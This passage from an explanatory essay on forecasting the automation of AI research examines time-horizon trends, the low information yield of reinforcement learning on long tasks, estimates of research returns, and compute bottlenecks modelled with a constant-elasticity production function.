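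Thomas Kwa objects to this sensitivity in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He points out that changing the difficulty parameter alone can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and he doubts that anyone can define horizons well enough to estimate that parameter.

Another weakness of the argument from infinity is that METR calculates task length from successful human attempts, while most attempts at very long tasks may fail. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but that doesn't mean mathematicians can generally prove such theorems in seven years. A model that succeeded on half of all tasks like this might be better than people and still have a finite horizon. Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, we still wouldn't know when growth will speed up. Anyone who had thought a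 one-year horizon was enough to automate research would have reason to expect automation later after learning that the horizon must be infinite.

The best direct measurements weakly suggest that doublings get harder rather than easier. Whitfill and colleagues' Llama and Qwen data bend slightly in that direction, though those models are old and a shortage of training text may explain the bend. The faster growth since 2024 looks more like easier doublings, but Kokotajlo himself leaned against that reading in December 2025. Other benchmarks had also sped up, including ones that nobody expected to accelerate in this way, and the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning (RL) was a plausible cause of the speedup.

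Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that doubling the length of task an AI can manage is already getting easier for software tasks whose results are easy to check. An agent that keeps noticing and repairing its mistakes can keep working indefinitely. In the step-by-step calculation from the previous section, repairing 90% of mistakes instead of 80% doubled the length of task an agent could manage. Repairing 95% doubles it again, as does repairing 97.5%, so each doubling takes half as many percentage points as the last.

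Whether this makes doublings easier depends on how repair improves. If the repair rate rises by a fixed number of percentage points with each round of progress, the horizon grows ever faster and becomes infinite when the agent repairs everything. If each round instead halves the share of mistakes the agent fails to repair, the horizon grows exponentially. Progress in machine learning often looks more like the second pattern. An agent also can't repair a mistake it can't detect, so Redwood's argument is most convincing for work that comes with good tests.

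In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project said its horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including doubt about whether any finite horizon would be enough for an automated coder. It now gives most weight to coding *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today and thinks an automated coder corresponds to about 20. He expects uplift minus 1, the part due to AI, to double every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 would take about 21 months.

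But the present uplift is hard to measure. The same calculation would give about 44 months if uplift were 1.04, the low end of a METR study that Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and about 13 months if it were 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey. The group is somewhat encouraged that uplift, revenue and time horizons all give similar dates, but the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

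Kwa models research automation without using horizons. In his model, the share of research tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it. Once most tasks are automated, a tenfold increase in effective compute divides the share left to humans by 1.7 to 4.6, depending on his assumptions. Combining Tadepalli's two values of *k* with Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity gives factors of 1.7 and 3.9. Their agreement with Kwa's range is encouraging, although he describes his inputs as educated guesses.

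His median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032. This assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, but it doesn't require each doubling to be easier than the last. Progress can therefore be fast with a growing supply of chips even if the infinity argument fails. In Tadepalli's model, easier doublings would raise only the capability returns, so progress on fixed compute wouldn't accelerate if efficiency remained the weaker side.

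### Learning from long tasks

Training a model to do long tasks may itself take much more compute. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which the AI Futures Project counts among the forerunners of its own model, forecast when advanced AI would arrive by estimating the compute needed to train a system like the human brain. Its median date was 2050. The calculation included the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of experience a model needs before it becomes clear whether a change has improved it. If the number of trials stays the same, lengthening each trial from a minute to a day multiplies the training compute by 1,440.

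Language models avoided much of the extra training that longer horizons require because pretraining gives them feedback on every token. RL on long tasks does require it. Ord makes this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), measuring feedback in bits, the standard unit of information. Learning which token comes next gives a model at most about 16 bits, and about 3 bits once it predicts most text well. An RL episode whose only feedback is success or failure gives at most one bit, however long it is.

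An attempt at a hard maths problem might take 10,000 tokens, which gives at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. Ord guesses that o3 needed about a million output tokens for tasks that take people about an hour and a half, which gives at most a millionth of a bit per token. Pretraining therefore offers roughly a million times as much information for the same compute.

The one-bit maximum applies only when the model succeeds half the time. At 90% success, the result gives 0.47 bits on average because it is more predictable, and at 99% it gives 0.08. A company could train on shorter tasks that the model already does well, but the model would learn less from each attempt. This also makes reliability harder to improve, because a model going from 99% to 99.9% success gets very little information from its successes.

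Returns to RL worsen only if the information gained per unit of compute keeps falling, as it does if tasks keep getting longer. A low but constant rate would raise the compute needed for every level of performance without changing the gain from a further tenfold increase, so it would not explain the poor returns that Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts. If the tokens an agent uses grow in proportion to its horizon, and the horizon doubles every four months, the compute needed for each bit rises eightfold a year. The world's stock of AI chips grows only about 3.3-fold a year. Better methods could make up the difference, but with unchanged methods, compute would not grow fast enough.

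Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. He also notes that some bits are far more useful than others. Whether a program works is nearly always useful to know, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website usually isn't.

Ord suspects that the main drawback of RL is a lack of breadth. RL can take a model to a superhuman level in one area, as DeepMind's Go systems showed, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder for DeepMind's system to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects at once. If Ord is right, the share of research tasks AI can do will grow mostly where companies have built training tasks, and a longer horizon on software benchmarks will be a poor guide to how well AI can do other research tasks.

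Time may be scarcer than compute. Ord cites the technology writer Steve Newman, who points out that a model would learn very slowly if each project took a month and yielded a single bit of information. A company can run thousands of attempts at once, so it would get thousands of bits a month. But if every update to the model has to wait for the latest attempts to finish, a thousand updates would take six weeks with one-hour attempts, nearly three years with one-day attempts and 83 years with one-month attempts.

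These are hours of elapsed time, and an AI system may finish a month of human work in a day. But it can't shorten waits, such as a training run that takes weeks. This is a particular problem for AI research, where many long tasks consist largely of experiments. Companies can update a model while older attempts are still running, but the model then learns from the behaviour of an out-of-date version of itself. A new system must also be trained before it can benefit from better methods. When the AI Futures Project added this delay to its model of AI progress in 2026, it found that progress after full automation would be somewhat slower.

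### Shorter lessons for longer tasks

The simplest remedy is to give feedback before the project ends. An automatic checker that scores a project at 100 stages could provide up to 100 bits instead of one. Ord accepts that partial credit could help but doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a single, more detailed score. Checking each piece of work separately looks more promising, because it also shows the model where it went wrong.

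Software is well suited to intermediate checks. Redwood Research describes having several AI systems write separate sets of tests, or having one system improve its tests as it works, so that a mistake in the tests is less likely to ruin the project. This approach would be harder to use for choosing a research direction, because a project can pass every intermediate check even if its research question turns out to be uninteresting.

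Falling costs help too. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a fixed level of capability gets five to ten times cheaper each year, while episode length grows about as fast, at eightfold a year. The savings don't cancel out the growth, because they are largest for older capabilities, and companies want to train their best models on the hardest tasks those models can manage. But training on tasks of any given length should become affordable fairly quickly.

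Models may also learn to do long tasks by training on shorter ones, since both require many of the same skills, such as checking a result or keeping useful notes. Sinha and colleagues' 2025 experiments offer some support, since training models to reason before answering stopped their earlier mistakes from causing new ones. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo nevertheless expects that automating AI research with scaled-up versions of current systems would involve training on many tasks that are much longer. He also thinks that learning from all the copies of a model that customers are using might make up for how little each copy learns.

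By late 2026, models could finish checkable tasks that take people about a week, so the cost of training on long episodes has not stopped horizons from growing so far. In the same round of METR's tests, the models failed to design useful evaluations, which fits Ord's prediction of depth without breadth. The AI Futures Project reports some evidence against him. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research ideas, though only on tasks with answers that could be verified. Companies rarely publish the length of their training episodes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the progress on week-long tasks came from practising long tasks and how much carried over from short ones.

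## How quickly returns to research effort diminish

AI systems that can work alone for a week will speed up research only while there are improvements left to find. The returns to research, *r*, reflect how quickly those improvements get harder to find. In the earlier worked example, raising *r* from 0.5 to 1.2 increased yearly efficiency growth from 2.5-fold to 1,500-fold, so small errors in *r* matter a great deal.

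### Estimating *r* from two growth rates

Eth and Davidson explain *r* with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. The model starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows, and *r* is about 0.63 (ln 2 / ln 3). If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, *r* is about 1.7. The first three doublings then take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

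Progress can be fast for a while even when *r* is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency rises about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

No company has fully automated its research, so estimates of *r* come from research done mostly by people. When progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

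Both growth rates are hard to measure. Epoch AI points out that detailed records of software progress are rare. For most areas, researchers have only an average growth rate, so they have to assume that progress was constant. Computer chess is an exception, because the ratings of chess programs form a continuous series. Research effort is even harder to measure, and the usual stand-in is the number of researchers or papers in a field. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applied this stand-in to several kinds of software.

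Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho also acknowledge that such estimates rely heavily on assumptions. A well-known study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies an *r* of about 0.32 for the United States economy as a whole. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho say this figure is reliable only if growth in the number of researchers really drove productivity growth, and that the raw data don't particularly support this assumption.

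In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise with paper counts for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of *r* are above 1 in all three areas and highest for language, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true values could be above or below 1. Chan and colleagues took averaged exponents from this work (λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01), which give an *r* of about 1.4. Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. They hope the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either one.

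The table collects the published values. Ranges for image recognition run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| What the estimate covers | Source | Central value of *r* | Range | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.8 | | Growing |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.1 | | Growing |
| Image recognition | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Growing |
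| Reinforcement learning | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.6 | | Growing |
| Solvers for logic problems | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 3.5 | | Growing |
| Software in general | *GATE* | 1.25 | | Growing |
| Vision, reinforcement learning and language | Ho and Whitfill | About 1.4 | Both sides of 1 | Growing |
| OpenAI, 2022–2025 | Ho and Whitfill | About 0.95 | | Growing |
| AI software | Eth and Davidson | | 1 to 4 | Growing |
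| AI software | Eth and Davidson | | 0.5 to 2 | Fixed |
| AI software once AI does the research | Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Fixed |

Many of these rows share evidence. *GATE* takes its figure from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, whose estimate for image recognition is also the starting point for both Forethought papers. Chess, the one area with a good record of output, gives a value below 1, though chess programs have little in common with language models. Data from computer science in general give some support to the high end of Eth and Davidson's range. Across many kinds of algorithm, efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7%, which gives an *r* of 4. Eth and Davidson advise being particularly cautious about that figure.

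### Why OpenAI's figure is lower

Counting papers leaves out compute, and the leading companies have expanded their compute faster than their staff. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a separate estimate for OpenAI that includes both. In natural logarithms, they put the yearly growth of its compute at 1.3 (about 3.7-fold), of its staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold) and of efficiency at 1.1 (3-fold). Compute gets a weight of 0.67, because they guess that it accounts for between 59% and 75% of OpenAI's research spending. Dividing output by the weighted inputs gives

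r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

This explains the 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues used in their forecast of time horizons. Counting only staff as input would have given 1.29, and counting only compute 0.85. Estimated returns for the same company over the same years can therefore be well above 1 or well below it, depending on what counts as effort.

Even the fuller list leaves out everyone who works elsewhere. For example, the "residual connections" in language models, which pass information around a layer of the network, owe a lot to work in computer vision. Universities probably add researchers and chips more slowly than OpenAI does, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise *r*. But ideas from outside the big companies may be less useful to those companies, because outsiders can't test whether the ideas work in the largest training runs.

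The estimate also assumes that compute keeps growing. For the case where compute is fixed and automated researchers can only add labour, Ho and Whitfill multiply *r* by labour's weight of one third, which lowers OpenAI's 0.95 to 0.32 and the 1.4 from paper counts to 0.47. With fixed compute, *r* stays below 1 even if efficiency grew much faster than estimated. If it had grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, OpenAI's *r* would be 2.0 with growing compute but only 0.67 with fixed compute. Efficiency would have had to grow more than 30-fold a year for the fixed-compute figure to reach 1.

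### How Forethought gets to 1.2

Forethought also holds compute fixed and reaches a value above 1. It starts from the estimate for image recognition and makes five adjustments.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Gains after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
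| No growth in the size of training runs | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The largest increase comes from doubling *r* to account for capability. If a company trains its next model with twice the effective compute, the model is better as well as cheaper to run, and Forethought has to decide how many extra researchers that improvement is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying *r* by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Without the doubling, *r* would be about 0.6 after the other adjustments.

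The cut for fixed experimental compute matters just as much. Forethought takes off a quarter, while Ho and Whitfill take off two thirds. Using their cut in Forethought's calculation would give a final value of about 0.5. Forethought makes a smaller cut because it argues that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Companies have more chips now, but the biggest runs have grown too, so the number of such experiments a company can run has hardly changed. If so, the historical record already reflects research with a fixed supply of useful experiments, and little correction is needed. Whether *r* exceeds 1 on fixed compute probably depends on which view of experiments is right.

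*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a different method and estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, also very close to the threshold. Given estimates like these, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds the evidence for accelerating growth in software inconclusive but strong enough to justify preparing for it. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that better software alone would sustain acceleration.

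The same piece gives 65% for better chip designs alone and 80% for increased chip production alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model such loops together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth could therefore still become explosive with an *r* below 1 on fixed compute, provided that the money and factories for more chips exist.

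### A condition with three terms

Estimates of *r* from history can't show how much a better model helps the people who build the next one. Cunningham and colleagues include this in a condition for progress that speeds itself up without any growth in staff or compute:

r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity. The paper sets *r* to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year. It sets the effect of efficiency on capability to 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index per natural-log unit of compute, assuming that a gain in algorithmic efficiency improves a model as much as an equal increase in compute. The remaining effect then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional index point has to make research at least about 15% more productive.

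Anthropic, for example, would meet the condition if the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

Nobody has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points below Opus 4.8 and came out when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point, well below 15%. However, the two figures concern different models. The 16 points are measured to Opus 4.8, while the staff survey comes from the system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

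With 9%, the product of the three terms is 0.56, so progress would gradually fade if inputs were fixed. But if the product stayed at 0.56, the feedback would still multiply the effect of any growth in staff or compute by 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. A company would therefore benefit greatly from automated research as long as it kept adding chips.

### What would move each term

Faster growth in efficiency would raise *r*. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, *r* would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% per point, which the self-reported 9% would meet. However, tenfold growth fits the index's actual rise much better with the slope of 4 from Meta's model families than with the slope of 6.5, and a slope of 4 puts the threshold at 12%, above the self-reported 9%.

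Faster growth in research effort has the opposite effect. If internal coding inference averaged 5% of a company's research spending and grew as fast as OpenAI's (a hundredfold in six months), research effort would be growing about 4.5-fold a year rather than threefold. Unless efficiency also grew faster, *r* would fall to about 0.73 and the threshold would rise to 21%. Spending on this inference is therefore one of the most useful figures companies could release.

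The effect of capability on research effort is the least certain term. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which over 16 points is only 2–4% per point. Much of research also consists of experiments, so research effort doesn't rise in proportion to engineers' speed. If labour has a third of the weight, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

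The average may hide a recent increase, though. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine of the 16 points, the condition would already have held over those nine. The index currently rises nine points in about seven months.

Research spending provides another way to estimate this term. In a simple model, the effect of capability on research effort equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by the value of capability relative to numbers. Earlier work implies a relative value between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 0.15, even the whole budget wouldn't be enough. If experiments still took two thirds of the budget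 after full automation, at most one third would be left for running AI researchers, and the product of the three terms would be between 0.33 and 0.65. Ho and Whitfill's estimates fell below 1 for the same reason.

The threshold would also rise if efficiency had a smaller effect on capability. With *r* at 1 and a slope of 4, it would be 25% per point. The term would shrink further if many new algorithms worked only in training runs larger than the company could afford.

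### Agents in a training contest

METR's NanoGPT experiment, published in July 2026, shows diminishing returns more directly, as the AI agents' gains levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. METR based the experiment on a "speedrun", a contest to train the model as quickly as possible. The *expenditure horizon* is the amount of money at which AI agents and human researchers achieve the same speed-up. Agents achieve more than people for the same money below that amount, and less above it.

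Cunningham and colleagues report that METR estimated, from interviews with contributors to the contest, that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' costs included inference and the chips for their experiments, and the contest's maintainer judged whether their changes were good enough to adopt. Suppose an agent's gains stopped at 2%. People could match that for $5,000, so the agent's expenditure horizon would be at most $5,000, however much more the company spent on the agent.

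METR's figure for human labour is rough, because contributors who describe their successes may forget the weeks they spent on ideas that failed. If so, people cost more than METR estimated, and the true expenditure horizon is higher.

Cunningham and his METR colleague Manish Shetty explain the plateau with an "apple-picking" model, in which agents quickly use up the improvements that are easy to find and get almost nothing from further searching. Suppose 16 improvements are within an agent's reach, and each $500 of searching finds half of those that remain. The agent finds eight with the first $500, four with the second, and two with the third, and after $2,000 only one is left. Running a thousand copies of the agent would find the same 16 improvements sooner, but no others.

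In the apple-picking model, extra copies of the same system eventually add nothing, whereas in Jones's equation more researchers always bring more progress, even if each adds less than the one before. This weakens the argument that a company can add researchers by buying chips.

According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos Preview did better at research than people who had 40 hours. This fits the same picture, because 40 hours of human work at $100 an hour costs $4,000, about the amount at which the agents in METR's experiment stopped improving. An AI system can therefore beat a person over a working week and still lose to a team that works for months.

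Speeding up a program is also a favourable case for AI, because the agent can test every idea by timing the program. Recent models do well on optimisation problems of this kind but fail most complicated debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause growth spurts. If training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even unlimited progress on that stage could at most double overall efficiency. Some components also have little room to improve. A low-level chip program that already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed can get only twice as fast.

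### What the companies' records show

AI companies have published several measures of how much AI has changed their own research, and the gains are smaller on the measures closer to actual progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. In the assessment described earlier, METR concluded from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

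The figures cover different periods, so they aren't strictly comparable, but bottlenecks and diminishing returns would produce this pattern. Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, and engineering is only part of research. If labour has a third of the weight, the fourfold gain would raise research effort about 1.6-fold, close to the part of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI.

METR's result can also be used to check the 9%. If the index rose by 15 points over the year, AI assistance made progress about 4% faster for each point. This assumes that growth in staff and chips otherwise only offset the rising difficulty of research. Progress speeds up less than effort does when researchers duplicate each other's work, so with λ at 0.6 the gain in research effort would be about 6% per point. At the top of METR's plausible range, where the speed of progress had tripled, that gain would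 be about 10%. All of these figures are below 15%. If the analysis that Naam cites is right, AI's contribution was smaller still.

Anthropic's automation index measures how much work people hand over to AI, not how fast research goes. In August 2026, 26% of the company's research and development work needed no more than high-level supervision, according to the index. If those tasks took no time and nothing else changed, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the reported gain would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%. The speed of research could rise much more or much less than the index does.

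OpenAI's success rates are a better guide to how useful the agents are. The rates rose quickly during 2026, but in October the agents still failed more than half of the tasks that take people two to eight hours, and Naam found slower progress at the 80% success level. Someone has to check an unreliable agent's work, so reliability probably determines how much research effort another index point adds.

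Even a clear acceleration would not show that progress had become self-sustaining. Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a condition much like that of Cunningham and colleagues, comparing how strongly better AI improves research with how quickly research gets harder. In his model, more compute or staff can speed up progress without making it self-sustaining, and progress can become self-sustaining well before anyone notices an acceleration. Researchers would have to measure both quantities over several generations of models to tell whether progress is self-sustaining.

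### Whether a better model starts afresh

The plateau in METR's experiment shows the effect of spending more on the same model. A better model may be able to find improvements that the old one couldn't, and returns would then be high again for a while. Cunningham and colleagues accept this point. They distinguish a loop in which cheaper inference allows more searching from one in which better algorithms produce better models, which then find better algorithms. The plateau weakens only the loop that depends on cheaper inference.

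Some evidence suggests that better models can find more improvements. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions in AI research, models released in 2025 did better than the people half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. But choosing well between options is easier than coming up with a good one, and METR's single run can't show whether the plateau moves as models improve. Running successive models on the same contest with the same budget would test this fairly cheaply.

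On fixed compute, a company needs algorithms about 17% more efficient to raise its next model by one index point if the slope is 6.5, or 28% more efficient if the slope is 4. Progress can sustain itself only if a model that is one point better moves the plateau by at least that much. If it moves the plateau only half as far, each new model will find a smaller improvement than the last one did.

In Burtsev's model, the benefits of an improvement arrive only with the next AI model, so improvements can't compound faster than once per development cycle, however much research a company does. Research also gets harder as a given approach nears its limits. With Burtsev's illustrative numbers, keeping progress self-sustaining four fifths of the way to the limit requires AI to help research five times as much as at the start. A major scientific advance could move the limit, but his model doesn't predict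 when one will come.

If a company's training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the index would rise by roughly 6 to 10 points a year even if the agents found nothing, and each new model could then look for improvements its predecessor missed. Diminishing returns are therefore much less of a threat to automated research when compute is growing than when it is fixed, though the new chips would do more good in larger training runs than in running extra copies of the old model.

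## Whether better algorithms need more compute

Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could run short of compute in two ways. They might be unable to run enough experiments to tell good ideas from bad ones, or they might find methods that help only in training runs too large for their chips. A growing supply of chips eases both shortages, so their severity matters most for progress on fixed compute. But it also affects how much a company gains from automating research while its supply grows.

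### What companies spend on experiments

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that 9.6% of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The remaining 90% or so included experiments of many sizes, but also synthetic data (text that models write for training other models) and models that OpenAI never released. Experiments alone therefore made up somewhat less than 90%.

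The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last months of the year. OpenAI did not report final training runs separately, so Epoch AI had to estimate their cost. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Combining the low figures gives $130 million, and combining the high ones gives $1.2 billion. The 10% is therefore rough, but even the highest estimate is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

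The pattern is similar at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final training runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure fits the idea that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works, but Z.ai's doesn't. All these shares measure spending. Experiments account for a smaller share of the computation, because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

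Companies also seem to use experiments to avoid larger training runs. GPT-5 had a smaller training run than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it probably took more compute in total to develop, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025.

Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies find them worth the money at today's prices. It doesn't show that research would stall without more of them, because a company with few researchers may use compute freely to save their time. Automating research would change that trade-off. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects a leading company with automated research to use about 35% of its compute for experiments and only 5–10% to run the AI researchers. If spending shares match each input's weight in research, as they do for a company that minimises its costs, labour would have a weight of only 0.12 to 0.22, with experiments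 making up the rest. In the earlier worked example, algorithmic efficiency would then grow about 4-fold a year instead of 23-fold.

### A production function with a ceiling

That example set the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments to 1. A *constant-elasticity production function* allows other values:

R = [a·L^ρ + (1−a)·E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*R* is research effort, *L* is research labour from people or AI systems, *E* is experimental compute, and *a* is the weight of labour. The parameter ρ (rho) sets the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1−ρ). As ρ approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the function becomes the earlier one, L^a · E^(1−a).

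It is convenient to measure each input as a multiple of its present level, so that *L*, *E* and *R* all start at 1. Suppose ρ is −0.4, labour and compute have equal weights, and experimental compute stays fixed. Then

R = [0.5·L^(−0.4) + 0.5]^(−2.5)

Ten times the labour raises research effort 2.4-fold, and a thousand times the labour raises it 4.9-fold. As *L* grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and *R* approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7.

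The table shows research effort, as a multiple of today's, for several values of ρ, with equal weights and fixed experimental compute.

| Labour, relative to today | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No limit |

Epoch AI used the value of −0.4 in an argument against software-only acceleration, citing an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories is about 0.7. The ceiling also depends on the weights, falling from 5.7 to 2.8 if compute has a weight of two thirds and rising to about 16 if it has a weight of one third.

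Doubling experimental compute doubles the maximum research effort that any amount of labour can produce, so a company can keep raising this limit by adding chips. Once labour is plentiful, research effort grows as fast as experimental compute. In the worked example, efficiency would then grow about 3.1-fold a year, far below the 23-fold that the example gave for automated research but still above the 2-fold with human staff. A severe shortage of experiments would therefore remove most of the extra speed from automation, but progress would continue as long as the supply of chips kept growing.

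### Four companies and two answers

Nobody knows ρ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They first worked out when progress would keep accelerating on fixed compute. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, *r* must exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that improvements get easier to find, because even a fixed human staff would then make ever faster progress.

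They estimated the elasticity from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs uses more compute per employee, and the increase is larger if compute can easily replace labour. The elasticity is the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute.

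Whitfill and Wu tried two versions of a model of research. In the first, research uses labour and compute, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. In the second, research uses labour and *near-frontier experiments*, whose size grows with the company's training runs, and the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

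A hypothetical example shows how the same history can lead to both answers. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, a company's staff grows tenfold, and its research compute and training runs both grow a thousandfold. Compute per employee has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so the elasticity is ln 100 / ln 10, or 2.

The elasticity can also be calculated by counting experiments. Each near-frontier experiment needs 1,000 times as much compute as before, and each unit of compute costs a tenth as much relative to wages, so an experiment costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The company runs the same number of experiments with ten times the staff, so experiments per employee have fallen tenfold. A tenfold fall after a 100-fold price rise gives an elasticity of 0.5.

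The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Spending data can't settle that, and this dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but if it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because the assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so that estimate depends mainly on how staff numbers changed.

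Some alternative calculations weaken the first result too. The elasticity falls from 2.58 to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and it is 0.89 with a different method of calculating compute prices. The 0.89 estimate is within the margin of error of 1, but an elasticity of exactly 0.89 would imply a ceiling of roughly 300-fold with equal weights. The second version gives values close to or below zero in all these checks.

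Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A much cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Davidson's case for a higher ceiling

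In a note for Forethought, Davidson argues that estimates from other industries exaggerate the shortage. Those estimates put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, which, with equal weights, gives ceilings from about 2 to 100. He thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

Part of Davidson's case is that the low ceilings are hard to believe. An unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, learn more from small ones and optimise every part of the training process. Factories have much less room for such gains. Davidson considers a ceiling below tenfold implausible, and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers and accepts that a sceptic could simply disagree.

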